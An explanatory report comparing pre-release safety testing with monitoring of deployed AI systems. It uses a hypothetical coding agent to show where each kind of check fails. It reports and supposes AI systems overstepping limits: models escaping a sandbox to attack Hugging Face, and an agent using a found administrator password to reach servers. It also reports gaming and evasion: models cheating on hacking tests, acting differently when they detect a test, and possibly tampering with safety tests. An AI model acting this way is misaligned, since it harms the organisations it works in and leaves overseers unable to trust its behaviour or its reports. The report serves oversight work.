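# External safety evaluators and external monitors of deployed AI systems: when they complement each other and when they compete

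## Who checks an AI system, and at what point

External safety evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or inspect its safety practices. They include government bodies, nonprofits and private firms. External monitors are people or software tools, also outside the developer, that track what an AI system does while people use it, and flag or block some of it. Evaluators have done most of their work before a model is released, while monitors can start only once the system is running.

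Developers check their own products first, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, warn that pace, scale and commercial pressure can leave a well-meaning developer with blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it, because the company's own teams know their systems best.

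### Models and systems

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers (called weights) used to turn an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email. A system is the model plus everything a developer or customer adds to it: the interface, the tools it can call, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the permissions that determine which files and machines it can reach. Hurel and colleagues point out that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. The European Union's AI Act regulates models and systems through separate mechanisms.

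A test result for a model doesn't automatically apply to a system that uses it. A model that can write working attack code poses a different risk in a chat window behind a strict filter than it does with access to a company's passwords. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the system is too small a unit to judge, because risk comes from software, computing hardware and a company's governance acting together, and because a model can do harm even if no outside customer uses it.

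### One coding agent, from training to a customer's network

Suppose a developer is building a hypothetical coding agent called Tiller, whose first large customer is an insurance company. Tiller takes an instruction in plain English ("find out why the claims page is slow, and fix it"), then reads files, writes code, runs it and tries again with little supervision. Real AI systems have already caused the kind of trouble Tiller might cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online library popular with AI developers, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website among the similar cases that companies later admitted.

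During training, Tiller takes in enormous amounts of code, then practises on programming tasks while the training process rewards the attempts that work. The developer's safety staff can read transcripts of those attempts, test checkpoints (saved copies of the half-trained model) and ask for a halt. Outsiders usually see none of this. Until recently they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a private evaluator based in London, tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking a place inside the companies when it wrote this, so it had something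 to gain from the argument. Its point about timing still holds, because tests on a finished model cannot show what an unfinished version did months earlier.

Next, the developer's engineers start using Tiller on the company's code, perhaps months before the insurer hears of it. Tiller is now a system with tools and permissions, even though nobody outside the company can buy it. The developer decides what Tiller may access and change, runs any monitoring there is, and can switch it off.

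Outsiders occasionally examine this stage. METR is a nonprofit that measures, among other things, how much long, independent work a model can carry out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes on the way to an answer). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed companies instead of single models, and it designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not a release was imminent. Each company approved which of its non-public facts the report could include.

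Government testers tend to start work as a model's release approaches. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to new models before deployment. CEPA notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By November 2026 it was called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth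 of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The testing agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide, at least on paper, for assessment after deployment as well as before.

Private evaluators get early access too. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests that covered long autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on companies' willingness to give it access and free use of their models. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit what these firms see or do without their evaluations.

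If any of these testers finds that Tiller will break into a server it should not access, the tester tells the developer, who decides what to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A government can still stop a model by other means. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have done its testing days earlier, but by Transformer's account its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

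Then Tiller goes on sale. If the developer runs it on its own servers, the developer can log and filter requests and answers, suspend accounts, or withdraw the product. Independent researchers can buy access like any other customer and probe Tiller. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, has an interest in what the model does once Europeans are using it.

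Finally, the insurer connects Tiller to its own network and gives it a login. The developer may still see the text that passes through its interface, but not necessarily what happens on the insurer's machines as a result. The insurer's security team can see which files Tiller opened and which servers it contacted, and can cancel the login or require a person's approval for certain actions. The team might also buy a monitoring product and place it between the agent and its tools. The vendor would then see the traffic too and might be able to block some of it.

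Other people learn about failures without running an evaluation or a monitor. The insurer's programmers notice odd behaviour and complain, a researcher reproduces it and publishes, and a regulator, where the law allows, asks for the logs after an accident. How much they learn depends on whether they see the agent's steps or only the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an agent booking a flight can make a huge mistake along the way and still produce a correct booking.

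The government tester who examined Tiller before release sees nothing of the insurer's network unless somebody sends the records.

### Four questions that tell the roles apart

When a check on an AI system happens, what it examines, what access the checker has, and whether the checker can intervene or only report are more useful distinctions than the checker's job title.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their habits. They therefore want auditing to include periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, new reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

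A check can cover a model, a system or a whole company, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. CAISI, the US centre, explains that developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure capabilities properly. A test of that sort on Tiller would show what the network can do, but not what the finished product will do in ordinary use, with its filters on and its permissions set by a cautious insurer.

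Hurel and colleagues set out the standard terms for access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access includes the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. These terms cover only access to the model, and an outsider may also need access to staff, internal records or the logs of a live product.

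Even the outsiders with the most access lack some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and a view of internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they have no access to customer data. The insurer's monitor, by contrast, has all of the customer's own traffic but no information about how the developer trained the model.

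Most evaluators can only report their findings, and how freely they can do so varies. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrowly defined redactions. Some monitors also only report, by sending alerts that a person may not read until days later. Others can block an agent's actions before they take effect. Only this second kind of monitor can prevent a particular bad action in the seconds before it happens, but it will also sometimes block a harmless one.

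### An evaluator who stays

The answers to the four questions usually differ between an evaluator and a monitor, but not when the evaluator works inside the AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors who would work with its internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months there and will investigate, among other things, whether models subvert their controls during the company's internal use. Under terms reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI will show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged.

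If Tiller's developer made a similar arrangement and the visitors began reading the previous night's flagged actions every morning, they would be doing a monitor's job, even if their contract called them evaluators, because they would be watching a working system through its logs. If they also had the right to suspend Tiller's permissions, little except their employer would distinguish them from the developer's own monitoring team.

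Not every embedded evaluator goes that far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so, will have staff on site at OpenAI for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations (tests for faults such as deception) and transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether they see anything more, and they will produce a report. This is evaluation, even though it happens inside the company. It is safer to label the activity than the organisation, because one organisation can do both jobs. Apollo Research, for example, tests models before release and also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher.

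### What adding a check could do

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. The same question applies to monitors, and it has no general answer because a check may work against only some failures.

Suppose the insurer tells Tiller to repair a broken program, and Tiller finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to enter a server it has no permission to use. A government team may have tested the model for this behaviour months earlier on a mock network, and the insurer may be considering software that monitors the agent's logins. For this failure, the software could reduce the risk by stopping a break-in that the test did not predict. It could repeat the test's work by looking for the same signs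 in the same kind of evidence, and miss the same cases. Or it could weaken the testing, if the developer or the government came to think that careful testing beforehand matters less once monitoring is available.

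## What testing before release can establish

Whether monitoring software would add anything to a government test of Tiller depends on what the test could have established. Testing before release is a good way to learn what a model can do, but a much worse way to learn how often the model will do it when customers use it.

### From an access agreement to a release decision

Government testing starts with an access agreement because neither the American nor the British testers can demand a model. The terms limit what the testers can later claim. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. A tester who is short of any of these is more likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model has, which is called a false negative.

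Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of testing on OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

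The testers then choose which dangers to look for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. The institute favoured areas where the harm could be largest, where government has special expertise, and where nobody else was already doing the work. For each area, it tries to map the steps between an ability and a harm. With Tiller, the steps might be finding a flaw in the insurer's software, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one server to the next. AISI had found that a model's scores vary greatly between parts of hacking, so a low score on one step doesn't justify skipping the others.

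To save time, AISI planned its tests in tiers. Automated questions and tasks take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two adapting prompts and inventing attacks by hand. After a large jump in ability, experts spend several weeks red-teaming the model (deliberately trying to make it do harm), and AISI may also run experiments that compare people working with and without it. AISI described this plan as an ideal it was still working towards. Evaluators who have a model for less than a week barely have time for the automated tests.

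To measure a model's ability, the testers work with reduced safeguards, or none, and try to bring out its best performance by rewriting prompts, adding tools and sometimes training it further. In 2024 AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model.

With the safeguards back on, testers can ask how hard it is for an outsider to reach that ability. They try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what it normally refuses. Developers run such tests too. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% doesn't show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use, because ordinary customers aren't trying to get around them.

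The testers report to the developer, which may fix what they found. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. The developer normally also decides whether to release the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

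### What a state can add

Private evaluators can hire biologists and hackers, but they normally can't read intelligence reports. AISI points out that working out how harm could happen often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them, and that a state tester can build this information into its tests. If an intelligence agency learned that a criminal group was breaking into insurers through an undisclosed flaw in their claims software, a government team could reproduce the flaw in a mock network and test whether Tiller finds it, without revealing the flaw to outsiders.

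This kind of work needs secure facilities and cleared staff. In June 2025 the published remit of the US centre, CAISI, mentioned unclassified evaluations, according to MeriTalk. The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 also support testing in classified settings, and officials from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability. Any model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If its developer has joined the voluntary program, the government then asks for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If testers got all 30 days, they would have about as long as AEF-1 recommends,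 and far longer than SecureBio had.

In August, a White House official said that the testing framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake.

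The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings. Adding an assessor would take some extra time, but it would let someone other than the agency that wrote the standard look for errors in it without revealing the secrets.

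### Who the government's testers answer to

Three new agreements in May 2026 brought CAISI's partners to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose earlier terms it had renegotiated. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer.

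The centre has also lost leaders quickly. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, and his successor resigned within months. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House under its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

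In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said in November that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits what the White House official told The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither article gives an example of a finding being changed.

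Closeness to power is not unusual for a government tester. AISI belongs to a ministry, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which Transformer counts among the reasons for the institute's influence. Critics have more reason to worry when a tester is close to power and also publishes little. AISI publishes enough of its methods and results for other researchers to challenge them. But if CAISSI finds a serious fault in Tiller and the White House tells it to soften the report, outsiders have no earlier or fuller version to compare it with.

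The most prominent government result since the Associated Press report is a test of OpenAI's two latest Astra models, published by AISI in London on 1 December. It is unclear whether the British and American governments both need to examine the same model. They have a memorandum of understanding about sharing research and tests, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of their work overlaps. None of the vulnerabilities listed in the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable came from CAISI. The American tests may have found nothing new, or their findings may have stayed confidential.

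A second tester is useful if it uses different methods. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of dangerous biology, but that an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. If Sequitur had reused OpenAI's questions, it would probably have missed those improvements.

There has also reportedly been a request that US testers see new models before the British institute does. If a developer allows only a week or two for all testing, the country that goes second may have time for only the automated tier, and a fault that it alone would have found could still be in the model at release. The order would hardly matter if there were months for testing.

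### What a model is able to do

AISI's December test illustrates what government testing does well. AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a mock computer network for practice attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike most cyber ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

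Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows machines by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

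One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, and twelve successes in twelve runs are also good evidence of reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time.

But the result applies to this test network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how it differs from a real one. No human security team defended the test network, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and there were no cloud services, which most companies now use. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal machines more easily than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the cyber security centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

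The test was also harder for the models because they had no human help, and AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could have improved the results. The institute therefore called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also tested the models with their protections against hacking requests disabled, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use.

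GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the other models' successes, because it might have succeeded with different prompts or tools, while no later test can change the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra got in. Testers still have to check how a model succeeded, since one that finds a shortcut to a high score may not have the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

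### Why use may not resemble the test

Customers may get a different version of the model than testers examined. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document quoted by thezvi, OpenAI noticed that the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and then changed which high-risk requests they would refuse. Anyone who tested the refusals before that change would have tested a slightly different product. After release, the developer may add web search or allow customers to train the model further, and other companies may publish software that makes it a better agent.

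AISI recommends testing a system again after significant changes, and CAISI's agreements allow for this. Repeat tests are practical for a major new version but much less practical for small changes that arrive every week, and no government tester will examine each customer's set of permissions.

Customers may also give a model work unlike the tasks in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that ensuring results mean much outside the test settings is very difficult. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can change the context a little at a time until the model helps with something it would have refused at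 the start.

Longer and more realistic tests help, and AISI has suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents working together adds sources of variation in the result. A test that closely resembles the insurer's network may therefore be harder to interpret than a simple one, and less useful to other customers.

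A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The OpenAI system card reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. thezvi suspects that the disagreement about GPT-6.2 Astra's ability in biology arose because the model held back when it detected a test. Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement just as well.

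When a model recognises that it is being tested, evidence of its good behaviour is weakened more than evidence of its skills. A model can hide a skill, but if it breaks into Zero Energy, it has shown that it can. If Tiller leaves a forgotten password alone in a mock network, it may have done so because the network looked fake. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's working notes, and Charnock and colleagues argue that access to these notes helps to distinguish a real limit from a refusal or apparent underperformance. NPR quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who still considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. That may well be true, but more because other evidence is scarce than because evaluations are strong evidence.

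Tests before release can also come too late, because developers use their models internally first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2. Its system card describes how a model that helps with research could alter the code or results of safety tests or mislead researchers about an experiment, and how the damage might carry over into later models. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 count back from the first release to trusted partners, so government testers may still arrive after the developer's own staff start using the model. Earlier access would help, and it is technically feasible because CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models, but developers would have to agree to it.

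### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose none of these problems existed. Testers have the final version of Tiller, it does not recognise tests, and they give it 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the work customers will ask it to do. It never enters a server without permission.

Call the chance of a break-in in any one session p. If sessions are independent, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, so the testers can give 3 in 10,000 as a 95% upper bound. (A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

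This might be reassuring for a small product, but if Tiller handled 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 break-ins daily. That is the upper limit consistent with the test, and the true number could be zero. Rates well below this limit would also be a problem. A version of Tiller that breaks in once in every 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of passing the test with no failures, and would then cause about 1,000 break-ins a day.

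More runs would lower the bound only slowly. Testers would need about 300 million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that Tiller causes at most one break-in a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million and 300 million about $50 billion. Most of Tiller's tasks would cost far less to run than an attack on a hardened network, but no testing agency could afford this many runs for every kind of failure it worries about.

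Testers can do better by concentrating on dangerous situations instead of sampling ordinary work. They could leave an administrator's password in an old file in each of the 10,000 runs. If Tiller ignored it every time, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 would apply only to sessions in which Tiller comes across such a password. If that happens in one real session out of 10,000, then 100 million sessions a day would include 10,000 such cases, and the bound would allow about three break-ins a day instead of 30,000.

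This is a large improvement, and it's the best argument for having experts design the tests. But it works only for dangers the experts have thought of, and it depends on knowing how often customers leave passwords unsecured. Somebody has to count those cases in real use, because a mock network can't show how common they are.

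## What a monitor of deployed behaviour can see

A monitor is suited to counting how often customers leave passwords where Tiller can reach them. It can also catch failures that no tester thought of. But it covers only the traffic that reaches it, and it often flags a failure after the damage has happened.

### Monitoring, filtering, logging and retesting

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in working use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published the report as NIST AI 800-4. This definition includes even a pre-release test repeated on the live product. A narrower definition works better for comparing monitors with evaluators, in which monitoring means examining what a deployed system does during real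 work, in order to find behaviour that needs a response.

Logging only keeps a record. The insurer could log everything Tiller does for a year without anyone reading the logs. A filter automatically stops or changes a request or an answer, and can do so without leaving a record. Retesting a live product uses inputs that a tester wrote, so it can show whether last week's update made Tiller easier to jailbreak, but not how many customers have tried to jailbreak it. One tool can do several of these jobs. For example, software that reads each of Tiller's commands and blocks some of them is both a monitor and a filter.

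A mistake at Anthropic shows the risk of letting one setting control both filtering and logging. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters and the logging, so reviewers never received the chats that had raised a flag. Anthropic could review the period later only because the raw transcripts survived. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything people had typed during that time, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

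People also monitor AI for reasons that have little to do with danger. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up and consistent
- human factors: whether people get good results and understand what the system is doing
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
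- large-scale impacts: whether it is good for people more widely

A company that only checks whether Tiller is online can truthfully say that it monitors its AI. Using software to look for unauthorised logins by Tiller is security monitoring, and charting how often Tiller's code passes the insurer's tests is functionality monitoring.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in performance). Among small firms, the figure was 9%. The paper also cites a finding from medicine, where regulation is stricter, that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

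### From a recorded action to a decision

Apollo Research makes Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. It has also tested Anthropic's monitor for such agents as an outside party, according to Apollo's *From Research to Product*. When Apollo introduced Watcher in February 2026, it argued in *Apollo x Tailscale* that human attention becomes the bottleneck once a company goes from one experimental agent to hundreds.

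Watcher records each session and examines the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to run a command, edit a file or use some other tool. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* explains that the quick checks come first because the agent has to wait for a decision. Fixed rules approve or refuse calls that need no judgement, such as a routine search through files. A small language model then scores the rest. It can approve a call but cannot refuse one, and anything it does not approve goes to a stronger model. The stronger model scores the call's severity from 1 to 10, and thresholds that the customer can change determine whether the call is allowed, refused or referred to a person.

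Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives figures from the company's own coding work. Of every 1,000 actions, the rules settle about 550. The cheap model approves most of the others and passes about 60 to the stronger model. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000.

The programmer using the agent normally decides whether to allow a call by answering a permission prompt. This is quick, but the programmer may be in a hurry to finish the task. If nobody can answer the prompt, as in some unattended runs of Anthropic's Claude Code, Watcher refuses the call. Watcher examines every Claude Code tool call before it runs, but with OpenAI's Codex it examines only the calls for which Codex asks permission.

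Whether Watcher would stop Tiller from reading the password depends on the threshold. On Apollo's scale, opening a file of credentials that the task doesn't require scores 5 if nothing else looks suspicious. The default threshold is 6, so Watcher would probably let Tiller read the password. Watcher would be more likely to stop Tiller from using it, because Apollo designed Watcher to block serious attempts to gain unauthorised access. An insurer that wanted to stop Tiller earlier could lower the threshold to 5 and accept more interruptions.

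Some failures don't show up in any single action. An agent may ignore an instruction over several hours, or claim to have finished work that it hasn't. Watcher looks for these in a slower review of the whole session. If the stronger model has scored any call at 7 or higher, a more thorough security review starts once the session has been inactive for an hour. This review can't stop the agent, but it puts its findings on a dashboard and can alert the insurer's security team.

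Somebody then has to act on the alert. The team could cancel Tiller's login, add a rule, delete the old file that contained the password, or report the behaviour to Tiller's developer, the only party that can retrain the model. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that the plan was often unclear once a monitor had found an anomaly.

Apollo reports that its monitor, Watcher, caught 92.9% of high-severity failures in a test, including all of those rated 9 or 10, and blocked no harmless calls. Apollo built the test, which contained 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, by inserting failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions. The results have some of the same weaknesses as those of a pre-release test, because Apollo was testing its own product on failures its staff designed, and real failures may look nothing like them.

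The figure of fewer than one block per 1,000 actions comes from ordinary traffic, so it is more informative about interruptions. But if Watcher blocked one action in 1,000, it would still interrupt roughly one in ten sessions that were 100 actions long.

### A hundred harmful sessions in a hundred million

False alarms become a much bigger problem when harmful behaviour is very rare. Suppose Tiller handles 100 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a first screen catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 100,000 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

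If a person needed ten minutes to review each alarm, the developer would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. So the developer adds a second, more careful automated review, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 99 | about 100,000 |
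| Still flagged after the second review | about 89 | about 1,000 |

With both stages, about one alarm in 12 is real, and 23 people could read all the alarms. But the two stages together miss 11 harmful sessions, including ten that the first screen had caught.

If harm were more common, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. With 10,000 harmful sessions a day instead of 100, the two stages would find about 8,900 of them, with the same 1,000 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. A vendor's claim about this share therefore means little to a customer whose agents misbehave more or less often than those in the vendor's test.

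Finding out what a monitor misses is even harder. In the example, the first screen leaves one harmful session among the 99.9 million it did not flag. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would almost certainly not find it. This is a good reason for makers of monitors to test them on invented failures, as Apollo does, despite the weaknesses of such tests.

Appeals reveal only some of a monitor's mistakes. Anthropic says in its *System Trust Reporting* that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither number is the false-alarm rate, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, and some people who were wrongly banned may not appeal at all. The figures also don't show how many accounts Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

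### How much developers review, and how soon

OpenAI says its monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review after about 30 minutes. Anthropic's coverage varies much more by type of traffic, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. One monitor reads every output from common agent software in which the model used extended thinking, but not the prompts behind them. Another reads both prompts and outputs, but only for 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents. It also reads 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of almost everything else.

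Anthropic's automated second stage then removes false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) a week for its researchers to read. Software therefore makes nearly all the decisions about what deserves a person's attention. At 50 a week, the 1,089 alarms left over from one day in the example would take about five months to read. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's researchers are months behind, because as far as anyone outside knows, the company has far fewer than 100 million internal sessions a day.

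The two companies' figures are hard to compare. Coverage is the share of traffic that reaches a monitor, and a monitor that reads all of it can still miss most of the bad behaviour. If a monitor reads a random 25% of the traffic and catches 90% of the bad behaviour in what it reads, it catches about 23% of the total. The 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI's monitoring leaves out may also come from unusual set-ups, where strange behaviour could be more common. According to rud.is, Anthropic admits that its coverage leaves out some use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, although the details appear only in the unredacted version.

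Developers can also notice problems in ways other than automated transcript review. Anthropic lists informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, checks on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), security monitoring and a way for outside users to report problems. If Tiller's developer used these methods too, a person checking a code change might notice what the transcript monitor had missed.

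The delay matters most when an action can't be undone. To decide which failures Watcher should block, Apollo asked how soon the harm would happen and how hard it would be to reverse. A security hole in new code can wait until somebody reviews the change, and an exaggerated claim in a research task can wait a few seconds or minutes. But the monitor has to stop an agent before it sends private data to the public internet.

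A review after 30 minutes would be soon enough if Tiller had deleted a file that the insurer had backed up, but too late if it had posted customers' medical records on a public website. If Tiller took one action every five seconds, it could take another 360 actions before the review. The insurer couldn't get the records back, but a late alarm would still let it cancel the login, take down the page and warn its customers.

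Finding an incident can take far longer than 30 minutes. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, nearly 2%, for closer review. Anthropic then used its own models, along with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened. One incident from January was not found until August, although the logs already existed, because nobody had run the right search.

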